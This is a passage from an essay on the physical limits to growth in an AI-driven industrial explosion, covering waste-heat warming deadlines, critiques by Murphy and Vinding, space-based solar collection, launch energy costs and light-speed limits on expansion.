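where *r* is the growth rate and *k* is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by present energy use. For boiling oceans *k* is about 10, so energy use growing by 15 per cent a year would get there in 67 years. They take the 15 per cent from the recent growth of data centres' electricity use but apply it from the start to all the energy the world uses. Data centres use less than 0.3 per cent of that. If only their share grew by 15 per cent a year, they would take about 40 years just to reach the starting point of the calculation.

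The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) makes the opposite objection, that 67 years is an upper bound, since the earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface boiled. At 15 per cent growth from today's total, waste heat would reach 2,000 TW in about 31 years. Both objections are right. AI's electricity use is too small for its present growth to heat the planet soon, but an industrial explosion that expanded the whole energy supply would cause serious warming within a decade or two.

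In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) calculate another short deadline, 6.5 years until the earth crosses a critical temperature threshold. They divide the heat needed for another 0.3 °C of warming by the heat the planet now gains each year. Greenhouse gases account for nearly all of that yearly gain, so the deadline has little to do with waste heat. Zhu and Zhu accept that AI's own heat is a minor factor at present.

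### Does this mean growth must slow?

Murphy uses the 400-year calculation to show that even modest growth in energy use becomes absurd within a few centuries. He doesn't mean it as a forecast, and he expects growth to stop much sooner. Fossil fuels made most of the past growth possible and will probably peak within decades, and he notes that nobody has found a new source of energy in the last 50 years. He also argues that economic output cannot grow for long once energy use stops growing.

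The lack of a new energy source is a weak reason to expect growth to end early, because solar power can still expand so much. The panels Binder describes, on 5 per cent of the world's land, would supply about 300 TW, 15 times what people use now. Murphy's stronger argument is that no technology can get around the limits on heat.

In *The future of growth* (2017), the philosopher Magnus Vinding extends the argument beyond energy. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that computers would reach the ultimate physical limits of computing within 250 years if their power kept doubling every two years. He also cites the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if the economy kept growing at its present rate for 3,000 years, every atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy equivalent to one person at today's standard of living. Vinding concludes that growth will fall to nearly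 zero soon by cosmic standards, and that people now live close to the time of peak growth.

Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher who commented on the essay, pointed out that earlier predictions of limits had also looked solid. Vinding answers that those predictions depended on guesses about food and minerals, whereas his depend on well-tested physics. He accepts that physics is incomplete and adds that the real limits could be lower as well as higher.

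His conclusion about the distant future is hard to avoid, but it does not count against a takeoff, because physical limits restrict how many times the economy can double, not how quickly. Hanson has suggested that the world economy might one day double every 7 to 16 days, and Vinding himself observes that growth which would otherwise take 3,000 years would then fit into less than 30.

Vinding has other reasons to doubt that growth will speed up. In earlier history, growth had tended to rise as the world economy got bigger, but it fell from about 6 per cent a year in the mid-1960s to about 3 per cent after the economy had doubled three more times. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, he adds that science has slowed, that chips are approaching physical limits and that many machines cannot become much more efficient. These trends all come from an economy in which people do the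 work and the research, so they are weak evidence about one in which machines do both. One of the trends has also reversed. Vinding thought the rapid growth in computing for the largest AI systems had stopped after 2018, but the largest computing sites have since grown very quickly.

The efficiency limits do apply to robots, so physical output can grow greatly only if the energy supply does. The energy supply can double about six more times before its heat becomes dangerous, which is enough for a takeoff by any ordinary definition. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* warns that if industrial growth is fast, a country leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage. This could plausibly happen within the first few doublings.

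### More room in space

The sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches the earth, enough for another 31 doublings. Nachtrieb and Smith call collecting it in space "the obvious next step". The usual proposal is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the sun. SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a far smaller constellation of AI data centres. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would profit from such projects.

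Collectors in space would not let the economy on the ground keep growing, though, because any power they beamed down to the earth would turn into waste heat, just like power from a reactor. To keep growing, the economy would have to move its factories and computers into space too.

Zhu and Zhu doubt that moving computers into orbit can help much, because computers there can lose heat only by radiation and launching them takes a lot of energy. The cooling problem looks manageable, since a data centre in orbit would need a smaller area of radiators than of solar panels. A flat radiator at room temperature gives off about 900 watts per square metre from its two sides, while a 25 per cent efficient solar panel produces about 340 watts per square metre near the earth.

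Launching is the harder problem. Suppose a rocket uses 400 MJ of fuel for every kilogram it puts into orbit, and a solar satellite produces 50 watts per kilogram. The satellite would take three months to generate as much energy as the launch fuel contained, about nine times as long as Binder's whole system on the ground takes to generate the energy used to build it. Growth could still be fast, but only if rockets and launch sites could multiply as quickly as the satellites. A swarm around the sun would also need far more material than it would be practical to launch from Earth, so robots would have to mine and build on the Moon or asteroids, and nobody has done either there on an industrial scale.

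Companies and governments might start competing for those materials long before the earth ran short. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to grab resources in space among the problems rapid AI progress could bring.

Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits growth. Nachtrieb and Smith picture a civilisation that spreads outwards as a sphere and uses the energy of every star it reaches. The number of stars grows with the cube of the radius, so to grow at a rate *r* the edge of the sphere has to move outwards at *r*/3 times the radius. It would have to outrun light once the radius exceeded

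3*c*/*r*

where *c* is the speed of light. At 2.3 per cent growth, this happens at about 130 light years. For an economy that doubles every year, it happens at 4.3 light years, roughly the distance to the nearest star. Yearly doublings could therefore not continue beyond the solar system at all. Even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light could add energy at a rate of only 3 per cent a year after a century, and 0.3 per cent after a thousand years.
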